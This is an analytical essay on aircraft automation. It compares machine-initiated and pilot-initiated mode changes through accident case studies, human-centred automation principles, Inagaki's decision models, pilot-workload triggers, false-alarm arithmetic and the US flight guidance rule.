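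The crew nearly restored speed control by accident. With the autopilot off, turning off both pilots' flight directors at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode. Asiana pilots had an informal habit, not mentioned in Boeing's manuals, of turning both off and then turning the instructor's back on, but that day the two flight directors were never off at the same time.

Roger Cox, who worked on the investigation, explains that pilots of older aircraft had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly, and that HOLD exists so they can move the levers without doing so. A pilot who triggers HOLD this way takes back control from the automation, often without thinking of it as a handback. The pilot at San Francisco moved the levers to stop a climb and did not mean to take responsibility for the speed.

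The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) reports that Asiana blamed both the throttle design and its pilots, while Boeing blamed only the pilots and said the system worked properly. Both can be right about how the system worked, since it can work as designed and still be badly designed. The NTSB put the crew's handling and monitoring first among the causes, including the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control". It listed the system's complexity and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors. NTSB (2014) asked Asiana to reinforce training in how pilots enter and call out mode selections.

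### A go-around nobody wanted

On April 26, 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300-600R was hand-flying an approach to Nagoya. According to FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the aircraft was descending through 1,000 feet when the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above the glide path, so the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to return to it.

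The crew then engaged the autopilots while go-around mode was still active. According to the official Japanese report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the first officer kept pushing the wheel against strong resistance, on the captain's instructions. This moved the elevators to lower the nose. To keep the aircraft on its go-around path, the autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface to which the elevators are attached, in the opposite direction until it reached its limit. The crew received no warning of this.

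Alpha floor applied full thrust as the speed fell and the angle of attack grew. The added thrust pushed the nose up, as the stabiliser was already doing. The captain took the controls and decided to go around after all, but the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed. The Aviation Safety Network lists 264 deaths among the 271 people on board.

A pilot started the sequence, but alpha floor, a machine-initiated protection, contributed to the accident. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that alpha floor had left fewer options and less time for recovery. It was one of twelve factors, which also included the position of the lever, the pilots' poor understanding of the autopilot, and unclear manuals. Airbus had already offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot if the pilot pushed hard on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines had not yet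 installed it because Airbus had called it "recommended" and not "mandatory". The modification became mandatory after the accident.

The commission doubted that training alone could solve the problem. It argued that people think less well under stress, and that routine training can only partly prepare them for functions they almost never use. It therefore asked for a review of the automation's design, including its displays and warnings.

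### Two disturbed radio beams

A go-around that a pilot did want failed to start at Munich on November 3, 2011. The crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 had chosen autoland because of low cloud, but did not tell the controller. The weather was good enough that air traffic control no longer kept departing aircraft clear of the localiser beam, and a small jet took off just ahead. BFU's *Investigation Report*, from the German investigators, allows this reconstruction:

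| Time from touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 seconds before | At about 110 feet, the departing jet begins to disturb the localiser signal |
| 6 seconds before | At about 30 feet, the error grows and the autopilot starts to follow it to the left |
| 0 | The left main wheels touch. The captain calls for go-around flaps and apparently presses the go-around switch |
| 2 seconds after | The captain begins to press the right rudder pedal, without effect |
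| 7 seconds after | The aircraft leaves the runway at 123 knots. The co-pilot presses the pedal too |
| 10 seconds after | The force on the pedals disconnects the autopilot, and the aircraft swings back to the right |
| 35 seconds after | It stops on the grass on the other side of the runway |

Nobody was hurt. The switch had no effect because the 777 disables the automatic go-around when one main wheel is on the ground and the calculated height of the gear is below 2 feet. The captain could still have pushed the thrust levers forward by hand but judged this more dangerous than staying on the ground. Both pilots then tried to steer against the autopilot, which was still on, much as the crew at Kennedy airport had done in the landing Norden describes. According to FlightGlobal, the same logic disabled the go-around switches on an Emirates 777 at Dubai in 2016, before its crew attempted a late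 go-around.

At Munich, all three of the aircraft's localiser receivers gave the same reading because they were all receiving the same disturbed signal. Having several receivers protects against the failure of one, but not against a distorted beam. Boeing's autopilots have a monitor that can detect some interference. When it does, the autopilot ignores the beam and holds a steady path using its own motion sensors. This avoids a lurch like the one at Munich, but it can create a different problem.

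On September 10, 2025, two A380s taxied in front of the glideslope antenna as the crew of a cargo Boeing 767 approaching Sydney was preparing for a practice autoland. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Descent below glideslope involving Boeing 767, VH-XQU near Sydney Airport* (2026) reports that the autopilot captured the glideslope too early, at about 4,000 feet, and lowered the nose. When it detected the interference, it switched to steady-path mode, but the path it held was too steep, and the annunciator still showed glideslope mode.

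The first alert came at 3,730 feet, 15 seconds after the nose dropped. The crew then discussed changing to a localiser-only approach while the aircraft kept descending at about 1,650 feet a minute. The relief pilot, sitting behind them, recalled telling them they were below the glideslope. The crew disconnected the autopilot 67 seconds after the alert, at 1,850 feet, and levelled off about 1,000 feet below the glideslope. The aircraft descended a little further before they went around.

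Boeing plans new software for the 767 in 2027. It will limit the steady path to a slope of 3.25 degrees, show "NO AUTOLAND" after 15 seconds, and disconnect the autopilot 10 seconds later, but only if the aircraft is still above 500 feet. With that timing, the crew at Sydney would have regained control at roughly 3,450 feet, almost a minute earlier. Boeing's remedy for an unannounced machine-initiated change thus includes another machine-initiated change, an obvious handover to the crew.

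### Does it matter who started the change?

The accidents at Amsterdam and San Francisco are almost a natural experiment. In both, the engines stayed at idle and the speed fell without anyone noticing. The aircraft had been too high, so idle thrust looked normal at first. Each crew had an instructor, a pilot under supervision and an observer, and each continued the approach below the height at which they should have gone around. The machine reduced the thrust at Amsterdam and the pilot reduced it at San Francisco, but this made little difference to what followed.

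One way to compare the six approaches is to change one thing in each and ask whether the outcome would have been different. The answers below are judgements, not the investigators' findings.

| Approach | If the change had needed the pilot's consent | If the pilots had known what the automation was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, 2009 | Probably avoided | Probably avoided |
| Bilbao, 2001 | Probably avoided | Probably not avoided |
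| Sydney, 2025 | Probably avoided | Probably avoided |
| San Francisco, 2013 | No difference, since the pilot moved the levers | Probably avoided |
| Nagoya, 1994 | No difference, since the pilot triggered the lever | Probably avoided, if they also knew how to leave the mode |
| Munich, 2011 | No difference, since the crew chose autoland | Possibly avoided, by disconnecting at once |

Pilots' mode awareness explains more of these cases than who started the automation. Better awareness would probably have prevented four of the six and might have prevented a fifth, while requiring the pilots' consent would probably have prevented three. Requiring consent would also have had a drawback, because the thrust reduction that went wrong at Amsterdam is useful on almost every other automatic landing.

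The two explanations are connected, because a pilot is more likely to be unaware of a change that the machine made silently, as at Sydney, than of a deliberate button press. It is also easy for investigators to blame "poor mode awareness" afterwards, since a crew that did not respond can almost always be said to have been unaware of something. That finding explains little unless they can also say why the crew was unaware, as the Dutch board did with the descent from above.

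Bilbao is the clearest exception. Even a pilot who knew exactly what the protection was doing would have had only five seconds to work out that the stick had to go forward before the nose could come up. Below 100 feet, pilots have no time to use what they know, so the machine's authority to overrule them matters more than their knowledge.

In four cases across both groups (Bilbao, Nagoya, Munich and the Lion Air flight), the pilots made the natural movement to correct the aircraft, and the automation opposed or ignored it. In three of these cases, the manufacturer later changed the software so that the pilot's movement would have more effect. After Munich, the airline changed its training instead. Whether the pilot can stop a function with the natural movement may therefore matter more than who starts it.

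### Why these accidents cannot give a rate

It would be wrong to conclude from three machine-initiated cases and three pilot-initiated ones that the two kinds of automation are equally dangerous. A rate needs the number of times each function acted, as well as the number of times it did harm:

accident rate = harmful activations ÷ all activations

Nobody knows how many times each kind of automation has activated. Pilots select modes many times on every approach, while protections such as alpha floor act rarely, so equal numbers of accidents would imply a much higher risk per activation for the protections. But protections act when the aircraft is already in trouble, and some of those flights would have crashed without them, so a fair comparison would have to subtract the accidents they prevented.

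Harmless activations are documented far less than crashes. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) concerns an Air France A321 approaching Paris in 2012, whose crew did not notice that the speed was falling. The high angle of attack protection activated, and the flight ended without injury or damage. Investigators happened to write a report on this flight, but most crews who dealt with faulty altimeters before the Amsterdam accident did not report them.

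The numbers are also very small. Even if these were all the accidents of their kind over some period, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 (the 95 percent interval for random, independent events). One group's true rate could be several times the other's, and each could still have three accidents. The six cases were chosen because they are well documented and instructive, so they are neither a complete count nor a random sample.

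Larger collections of data avoid some of these problems. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written for the FAA by regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, combined accident and major incident reports with pilots' voluntary incident reports and observations of crews on ordinary flights. The observations are especially useful because they include errors that the crew caught. The report found that pilots still got confused about autoflight modes, and sometimes relied too heavily on automation and were reluctant to step in. An FAA team had identified similar weaknesses in 1996, and they persisted even though the accident rate had since fallen to the lowest level on record.

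The group's findings support the view that mode awareness is a general problem, not one limited to a few famous crashes. They are less helpful for determining whether the pilot or the automation started a mode change. The group's category of "mode selection errors" covers mistakes in what the pilot selected, so it fits San Francisco better than Amsterdam. The data also predate much of the current fleet, and there seems to be no newer study of comparable breadth. The incident at Sydney is more recent but shows only that unannounced mode changes still happen. Boeing had warned crews about this behaviour on the 767 in a November 2021 bulletin, after several similar reports, and the pilots at Sydney remembered the bulletin after they had landed.

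## Does responsibility for the flight require that the pilot decide?

The main argument for leaving reallocation to the pilot does not depend on accident rates. It starts from the pilot's responsibility:

1. The pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight.
2. Responsibility for something requires authority over it.
3. A machine that reallocates tasks by itself reduces the pilot's authority.
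4. A machine should therefore not reallocate tasks by itself.

The argument that it does comes mainly from Charles Billings of NASA, who called his approach human-centred automation. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, assumed that pilots would continue to bear ultimate responsibility for safety and concluded that they must be in command. In his account, pilots must be involved in the operation to command effectively, and they must be informed to be involved. They must be able to monitor the automation, so it has to be predictable. The automation must also monitor the pilots, because people fail too. Pilots must know what the automation is meant to do, and the automation must have information about what the pilots intend.

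Billings also wanted people in command for the practical reason that aircraft and weather do things no designer foresaw. In 1989, for example, an engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 destroyed the hydraulic controls and left the crew to steer towards Sioux City with engine thrust. People can reason about a failure they have never seen, and Billings thought that computers could do so only in narrow, well-understood domains. Computers have improved a great deal in the 35 years since he made that judgement, but an airliner's flight control software still follows rules its designers wrote in advance.

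The claim that adaptive automation reduces authority comes from a 1994 paper by Billings and the engineer and psychologist David Woods. In a passage that Prinzel quotes, they called adaptive automation a "potentially serious threat" to the authority that pilots need to fulfil their responsibility for safety. A bracketed phrase in the quotation limits the warning to the technology's present state of development. If the threat comes from immature technology, better technology could remove it, so the warning is weaker than the four-step argument, which would apply even to a perfect machine.

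### What the law requires

The American regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any operating rule in the same part of the regulations to the extent needed. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares this power to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail.

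The rule determines which person has final authority, but it doesn't require that person to approve everything the aircraft does. The same country's regulator has certified Airbus aircraft whose pilots cannot pull past the angle-of-attack limit in normal law. Those aircraft could not legally fly as they do if final authority meant that no machine could act against the pilot's wishes.

### Must the pilot approve every change?

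A captain is responsible for the first officer's flying without approving each movement of the stick. The captain needs to know what the first officer is doing and be able to take over. If responsibility requires only this much authority over a machine, the machine may start a change as long as the pilot can see and stop it. Billings's principles allow this, because they say a pilot can stay in command by managing the people and machines to which the pilot has delegated control. Billings also wrote that designers must automate tasks so urgent that people may be unable to perform them effectively.

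Near the ground, however, a pilot who is able to stop a change may not have time to do so. The crew at Bilbao could have ended the protection, but they had only about five seconds to work out how. Defenders of pilot initiation can fairly say that such a veto leaves the pilot responsible for something the pilot does not control.

The same shortage of time weakens the pilot's authority to start a change. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that it may be unwise to blame an operator who had full authority but almost no time to use it. Even an operator who understands the situation perfectly can be too late to act or instruct the machine.

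Pilots can also gain authority through machine-initiated changes and lose it through changes they initiate themselves. An autopilot that disconnects itself gives the pilot more control, whether or not the pilot wants it. At Nagoya, the first officer triggered go-around mode, and the autopilot then trimmed against the crew.

The last step of the argument, from authority to a ban, is the weakest. Billings values the pilot's authority because it serves safety. If the pilot's decision makes the flight less safe in some situations, the same reason supports giving authority to the machine in those situations. A collision over southern Germany in 2002 is a possible example. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, recounts that the two aircraft's collision warning systems had coordinated their commands, telling one crew to descend and the other to climb. Both crews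 descended. Pilots were allowed to disregard such a command if they were sure it was wrong, but one crew's freedom to do so also put the other aircraft at risk.

### When there is no time to ask

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer, tried to work out mathematically when a machine should decide. His main example is an engine failure during takeoff. Before takeoff, the crew calculates a decision speed, V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. At or above V1, the pilot should continue, because the aircraft can no longer stop on the runway but can still climb away with one engine out.

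The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the warning, interpret it, decide, and begin to pull back the throttles. Inagaki (1999), in *Situation-Adaptive Autonomy*, gives these figures:

- Crews reject about one takeoff in 3,000.
- About one rejected takeoff in 1,000 ends in an accident or incident in which the aircraft runs off the end of the runway.
- In 58 percent of those overruns, the crew rejected the takeoff above V1.
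- Crews could have avoided 80 percent of the overruns by continuing or by braking correctly.

Multiplying the first two figures gives one overrun in about three million takeoffs, so the error is rare. But most of the overruns began with a decision that broke the rule.

Inagaki's model compares the expected loss if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the automation does. The expected loss is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. The warning may be false, the pilot always takes some time to react, and the pilot may misjudge the warning or be unable to decide whether to believe it. The result depends on when the warning comes:

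| When the warning comes | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when only the automation could begin stopping in time | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when neither could begin stopping in time | The automation |

The last row is easy to understand. Once it is too late to stop, continuing is right whether or not the engine has failed. The automation always continues, while a pilot who noticed the failure just before V1 may think there is still time to stop. Leaving the decision to the pilot therefore adds a loss of roughly

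chance that the pilot rejects too late × extra cost of an overrun

which is above zero if pilots ever make this mistake. Far below V1, there is time to think, and a pilot may recognise a false warning that the automation would obey.

This is a proof about a model, and the result in the last row follows almost directly from the assumptions. The result still disproves the claim that the pilot should decide in every case, since one clear exception is enough. But the exception is narrow, because the automation in that row only continues the takeoff. Inagaki rules out letting it reject a takeoff that the pilot is trying to continue, because no pilot would accept that.

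A better display may also provide much of the benefit of automating the decision. "Engine failure" means stop at one speed and go at another, so the pilot has to interpret the warning at a critical moment. In the model, a display that shows "Go" makes the pilot as good as the automation in the last row. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which a "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than an engine failure caution. But such a message can quickly go out of date, because the right action changes at V1. According to Inagaki, another experiment by the three showed that the better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as passing authority between pilot and machine did.

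The analysis supports machine authority if there is too little time for consent and the machine's data are enough to determine the right action. Alpha floor arguably meets both conditions, because an aircraft that is about to stall on approach nearly always needs more thrust. A system that takes over the descent because the pilot's heart rate has risen meets neither, since there is usually time to ask and a fast heartbeat does not show which task the pilot wants to give up. The decision to go around falls in between, because no single speed or height determines whether it is right.

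### Help that completes what the pilot is doing

Pilots may object less to a machine that carries out their intention than to one that replaces it. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, extended the speed brakes to descend faster and then strayed off course. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied maximum thrust, but nobody retracted the speed brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. A pilot would hardly ever want speed brakes and maximum thrust together, so the machine could safely treat the extended speed brakes as a mistake.

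Inagaki proposes that automation may take life-saving actions without an instruction if the operator has approved them beforehand. This could reconcile machine initiation with the pilot's authority, depending on what counts as approval. A pilot who arms a function before the approach has clearly approved it. But if accepting a job on the aircraft type also counts, pilots have approved every function the manufacturer installed, and requiring approval would not rule out any of them.

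Some combat aircraft have a system that warns the pilot to pull up, then takes control and pulls up itself only if the pilot does not respond strongly. The terrain warning system on airliners typically gives its final warning 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact and leaves the escape to the crew.

One argument for having the computer act instead of warn is that drivers don't always obey warnings. In Inagaki and Sheridan's analysis of car driving, a warning prevents an accident only if the computer detects the danger, it detects that the driver has not responded, and the driver then obeys. If the probabilities were 0.95, 0.95 and 0.8, the warning would work in 72 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8). Automatic braking does not need the driver to obey, so it would work in 90 percent. But a false alarm is more serious if it makes the car brake hard in traffic than if it only annoys the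 driver.

Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish a machine that makes up for a missed action from one that blocks a wrong action. The distinction comes from a driving simulator experiment in which Inagaki and colleagues tested both. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a dangerous lane change, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. To address this reluctance, Inagaki and Sheridan propose a steering wheel that stiffens but lets the driver overcome the resistance, much as the 777's control wheel resists a steep bank. Airline pilots are better trained than drivers, so the results may not apply to them exactly.

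### Pilots already fly with protections they did not select

Airbus pilots fly every day with high-angle-of-attack protection and alpha floor, which act without the pilot's decision. If responsibility required the pilot to decide every reallocation of control, these functions would be unacceptable too. Pilots' acceptance of them is only moderate evidence, because airlines choose the aircraft and pilots have little say, but captains who fly with them are still in command in any ordinary sense.

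A defender of pilot initiation can reply that these protections are simple, predictable and brief, and that they act at the edge of the flight envelope, where a pilot rarely intends to be. A system that estimated workload and took over whole tasks would act during ordinary flight, for reasons the pilot could not see. The pilots who judged the storyboards of Dorneich and colleagues made a similar distinction between obvious and opaque rules.

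The reply is sound within limits, but it describes the existing systems too favorably. The protection at Bilbao, with its forecast term, was neither simple nor predictable from the cockpit, and alpha floor is not necessarily brief, since the extra thrust stays on until the pilot intervenes. Billings also describes the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner, then entering service. In certain phases of flight, its automation tried to infer the pilots' intentions and adjusted aircraft and engine settings to match recommended procedures.

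The reply also concedes that a machine may start some changes. The remaining dispute is over how well the pilot can predict and understand those changes, which is separate from the argument about responsibility.

### "What is it doing now?"

Woods called automation strong if it acts on its own authority, and silent if it gives little feedback about what it is doing. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) drew on surveys, incident reports, simulator studies and conversations with pilots. Pilots typically asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Crews generally discovered their misunderstandings from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, for example when the aircraft flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off. On final approach, crews may discover a misunderstanding too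 late.

According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the crew does not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback. Only the first condition concerns who starts the change. The other two could be improved by better training and displays, and can cause trouble even if the pilot engaged the automation. In 1985, for example, an engine failed on a Boeing 747 cruising at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. The autopilot, which the crew had left on, held the aircraft straight by lowering the left wing but gave the crew little feedback, and the pilots concentrated on the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled right and dived, and the captain did not regain control until 9,500 feet.

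Some researchers therefore ask whether automation can be a good team member. Prinzel reports Malin and Schreckenghost's criteria, which are that it should be reliable, communicate well, coordinate its work with others and accept direction. A good first officer meets all of these without being jointly in charge. Cahill and colleagues go further and describe the crew, the automation and their proposed assistant as "in charge together," which is hard to reconcile with a regulation that names one person as the final authority.

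Communication could also allow a compromise between asking for consent and acting silently. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's widely used scale of automation has ten levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. Human-centred automation, strictly applied, stops at level 5. Inagaki added a level 6.5, at which the computer announces an action and then immediately carries it out. The announcement is meant to prevent surprise in emergencies that leave no time for a veto, but the pilot still has to take it in while the aircraft is already responding.

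### Choosing is work too

Asking the pilot to decide adds work, often when the crew is already busy. Woods and Sarter call the general problem the escalation principle: the more trouble a crew is in, the more it has to monitor, communicate and work out, and any effort needed to use the automation tends to come at the same time. This supports Rouse's case for letting the aid start the change. Fatigue may make the problem worse. Inagaki cites a 1993 experiment in which tired participants were less likely to switch on automation, even when they were supposed to use it.

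The escalation principle also counts against machine-initiated automation, because working out what an independent machine is doing gives the pilot extra work at a bad time. Inagaki describes the same trade-off in how the pilot and computer exchange information. If the pilot tells the computer what they plan to do, misunderstandings are less likely, but the pilot has more to do. If the computer predicts the pilot's actions from a model, the pilot has no extra work until a wrong prediction causes a surprise.

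Deciding earlier avoids some of this burden. A crew that arms a function during the approach briefing decides while it still has attention to spare, and the machine can act later without interrupting the crew. However, arming cannot cover an event that nobody expected.

### What manufacturers and pilots' associations hold

Boeing and Airbus both make the crew ultimately responsible for the flight, and disagree mainly about whether pilots may exceed the limits of the flight envelope. Airbus's cockpit philosophy gives the crew full authority through simple, intuitive actions, with protection against overstressing or overcontrolling the aircraft. Its "golden rules" for pilots are to use the appropriate level of automation, to understand the flight mode annunciator at all times, and to take over if things do not go as expected. So in normal flight, both companies leave the choice of automation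 to the pilot.

Pilots' associations have focused on the number of people in the cockpit. In 2023, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, the American union ALPA and the European Cockpit Association joined forces to oppose plans for airliners with only one pilot at the controls. They argue partly, as Billings did, that people can deal with failures that designers did not anticipate. Their case also bears on who should start a change, because a second pilot can notice that the first is overloaded and take over some work without waiting for a request.

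## Can a trigger be reliable enough to certify?

A second pilot can tell from a missed radio call or a tense voice that the first is overloaded. A machine that takes over work when the pilot is overloaded needs a trigger based on a measurable sign of overload and a threshold at which to act. Before approving the trigger, a regulator would want to know how often it fires wrongly, how often it fails to fire, and what happens to the aircraft in each case.

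### What a machine can sense

O'Hara and Higgins, and the writers they review, describe five main kinds of trigger besides the pilot's own commands. The response times below are rough because they depend on the design.

| Trigger | What the system senses | How soon it can act | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft state or critical event | Speed, angle of attack, height, nearby traffic, an engine failure | Within a second or two | A sensor fails, or the designer did not foresee the situation |
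| Pilot performance | Errors in path or speed, missed calls, slow responses | Seconds to minutes, once performance has dropped | Gusts or a deliberate deviation look like poor flying |
| Physiology | Brain activity, heart rate, gaze, breathing, sweating | About a second for closed eyes, up to minutes for workload | The same signal has several possible causes |
| Model of the pilot | Differences between what the pilot does and what the model expects | When an expected action is overdue | The pilot has a good reason to do something else |
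| Combination | Two or more of these | As soon as the combined condition is met | The parts share a cause of error |

A trigger based on the aircraft's state measures the danger directly. Airspeed and angle of attack each have one true value, and engineers can check a sensor against it. Such a trigger can also act quickly. The 777's autothrottle activates after only one second at low speed. A state-based trigger fails when the sensor is faulty, as at Amsterdam, or when the designer's formula does not suit the situation, as at Bilbao.

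A system can also respond to an event instead of measuring the pilot's condition. O'Hara and Higgins note that a change in a nuclear plant's state may be expected to change the operators' workload, and in a cockpit a late change of runway could be used as a similar trigger. But the runway change shows only that most crews would be busier, and a crew that knows the airport well may not need help.

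Performance triggers measure how well the crew actually flying does the main task, such as holding the glideslope, or a secondary task, a small extra job that people do worse when the main one absorbs them. Prinzel describes a 2002 experiment in which performance on a secondary task determined when the automation would help air traffic controllers. The psychologist Mark Scerbo objected that such a system is "entirely reactive", because it cannot help until performance has already suffered. On approach, the system also has to work out whether a deviation comes from a struggling pilot or a gust, and the aircraft would descend 117 feet in the ten seconds that might take.

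Physiological measures may give an earlier warning, since a pilot may be struggling before the flying gets worse. A 2021 NASA presentation describes one such system. One device records brain and heart signals, another tracks the eyes, and others measure breathing, pulse and skin response. A computer synchronises the signals, and a machine-learning program predicts the pilot's state in real time during simulated flight.

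Some of the best-known experiments used brain waves to decide when a person should do a tracking task by hand. The computer calculated an index of engagement,

engagement = β ÷ (α + θ)

where the letters stand for the strength of the brain's electrical activity in three frequency bands. Fast beta waves tend to accompany concentration, and the slower alpha and theta waves relaxation or drowsiness. Early systems typically averaged the signal over about 40 seconds, in which an aircraft on the glideslope descends some 470 feet. A shorter average responds sooner but jumps about more. The index also has to survive a frown or a clenched jaw, because muscles produce electrical signals of their own.

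Heart and eye measurements have similar problems. A fast heartbeat may come from workload, fear, coffee or a hurried walk back to the seat. An eye tracker can detect closed eyes almost at once, but a pilot who stares at the runway for ten seconds may be flying carefully or have forgotten to check the airspeed.

### What does "99 percent accurate" mean on an approach?

Researchers try to resolve such ambiguities by combining signals. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) used physiological and behavioural data to classify the mental workload of people doing a simulated surveillance task, and also studied assistance triggered by such monitoring. Studies of this sort usually report the percentage of short time windows that the program classifies correctly, a figure that can sound much better than it is.

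Suppose a program checks the pilot every ten seconds during a five-minute approach, and is right 99 percent of the time about pilots who are coping well. That would be a generous figure for a workload estimate. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the 30 checks is

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

or about one approach in four. To bring false alarms down to one approach in 100,000, the program could be wrong in only one check in three million. Requiring three alarms in a row helps a great deal, and reduces the rate to about one approach in 36,000, but the third check comes 20 seconds after the first, when the aircraft is 233 feet lower. The true improvement would also be smaller, because a pilot whose signals mislead the program at one check will probably mislead it at the next.

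A regulator would therefore need to know the rate of false alarms per approach in airline service, across pilots of different ages, habits and states of health. Laboratory accuracy isn't a substitute, because programs trained on some people often do worse on others, and volunteers in a simulator differ greatly from captains at the end of a night flight.

### Models, combinations and thresholds

A system can use a model to predict what the pilot should be doing and look for departures from that prediction. Prinzel traces one such scheme to the 1980s, when Norman Geddes, William Rouse and colleagues proposed invoking automation based on information about the system, the environment and the operator's expected behaviour. If an airliner is at 1,000 feet with its landing gear up, the system can infer that the crew has forgotten something. It is harder to infer a mistake when a pilot stays fast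 on final approach, because the controller may have asked for that speed. O'Hara and Higgins do not count models as a separate kind of trigger, because a model can help the system interpret any of the others.

Parasuraman and colleagues argued that combined triggers would be more robust, but how much they help depends on how the system combines them. If either sensor can trigger a takeover, the system misses fewer real cases but makes more false takeovers. If both must agree, the reverse is true.

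Every trigger that relies on a changing measurement also needs an invoking threshold. O'Hara and Higgins warn that if a person's performance drifts across the threshold every few seconds, the automation will switch on and off with it. They add that physiological signals can change fast enough to make this worse. A designer can set a higher threshold for taking a task than for returning it, or make the automation keep the task for a minimum time. Both remedies work against the pilot near the ground. An aircraft at 1,000 feet is 86 seconds from touchdown, so automation that took the controls at that height and kept them for at least a minute would in practice keep them until the flare.

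### The arithmetic of a rare event

Even an excellent trigger can be wrong most of the times it fires, if the event it looks for is rare enough. The figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose an approach truly needs a machine takeover once in 10 million, and the trigger catches every such case but also fires wrongly once in 100,000 approaches. In 10 million approaches there will be one true takeover and

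10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100

false ones. Airlines fly roughly 40 million flights a year, so a fleet equipped with this system would have about four needed takeovers a year and 400 false ones, more than one a day. Pilots would soon learn to distrust it.

Three changes to the design could improve the ratio:

- a better sensor, which fires wrongly a tenth as often;
- a second sensor that must agree with the original one, which fires wrongly in 1 approach in 1,000 and detects 90 percent of real cases;
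- a prompt that the pilot can answer to stop the takeover, assuming that 99 percent of pilots who are well answer in time and that pilots who need the takeover never do.

| Design | False takeovers in 10 million approaches | True takeovers | False for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Better sensor | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Second sensor, fully independent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
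| Second sensor, sharing the cause of a tenth of the false firings | 10 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Prompt the pilot can answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding a second sensor is by far the most effective remedy, provided its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Otherwise it is not much better than improving a single sensor. For example, heart rate and breathing monitors would both react to a pilot who has just hurried back from the cabin. A heart monitor and a check on whether the pilot has touched any control are less likely to be wrong at the same time.

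The prompt is inexpensive and needs no new sensor, but pilots still receive the 100 false prompts, some of them at bad moments. A confused pilot might also dismiss a prompt out of habit when he or she needs help. Near the ground, there may be no time to wait for the pilot to answer.

The ratio alone does not settle whether a system is worth having, because a false takeover may be harmless. If a true takeover prevents an accident with probability *s*, and a false one causes an accident with probability *h*, the system prevents more accidents than it causes only when

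(rate of true takeovers) × *s* > (rate of false takeovers) × *h*

With the original trigger and *s* at 0.8, *h* must be below 0.008, which is one accident per 125 false takeovers. An unnecessary burst of thrust at 1,500 feet would probably meet this limit easily, but an unnecessary change of flight path at 50 feet might not.

### The flight guidance rule

In the United States, the rule for autopilots and autothrottles on large aircraft is eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*. Its text as of June 2026 contains no clause that forbids a system from engaging itself. It does restrict how any engagement may happen, and how the pilot can end it:

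- Each pilot must have quick disengagement controls for the autopilot, on the control wheel or its equivalent, and for the autothrust, on the thrust levers.
- Engagement may not disturb the flight path by more than a "minor transient", one that does not significantly reduce safety margins and that the crew can easily deal with.
- The system must show its current mode, including armed modes, transitions and reversions.
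- The autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew pushes against it.
- Disengagement of the autopilot must set off a warning that pilots can both see and hear, and disengagement of the autothrust a caution.

The rule even requires the aircraft to have some automatic protection against speeds too far outside the normal range when the flight guidance system is in use.

The FAA's guidance, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), allows autothrust to engage itself to protect against unsafe speeds, which it calls by the pilots' term, "wake up". The transition should be smooth and visible to the crew, and the reason for it should be "clear and obvious". Falling speed is an obvious reason to add thrust, but a pattern in the pilot's brain waves and eye movements would be a much less obvious reason for the autopilot to engage. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may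 propose another way of complying, but the rule itself would still require the design to minimise crew confusion.

Under the guidance, the system need not intervene much on approach. If thrust is insufficient to hold both the glideslope and the desired speed, the system may leave the glideslope to protect the speed, stay on it and sound an alert, or sound an alert and disengage. In each case the FAA expects the pilot to add thrust and regain the path, or to go around. A system can therefore comply even if it only warns the pilot or hands back the controls as the aircraft slows towards a stall.

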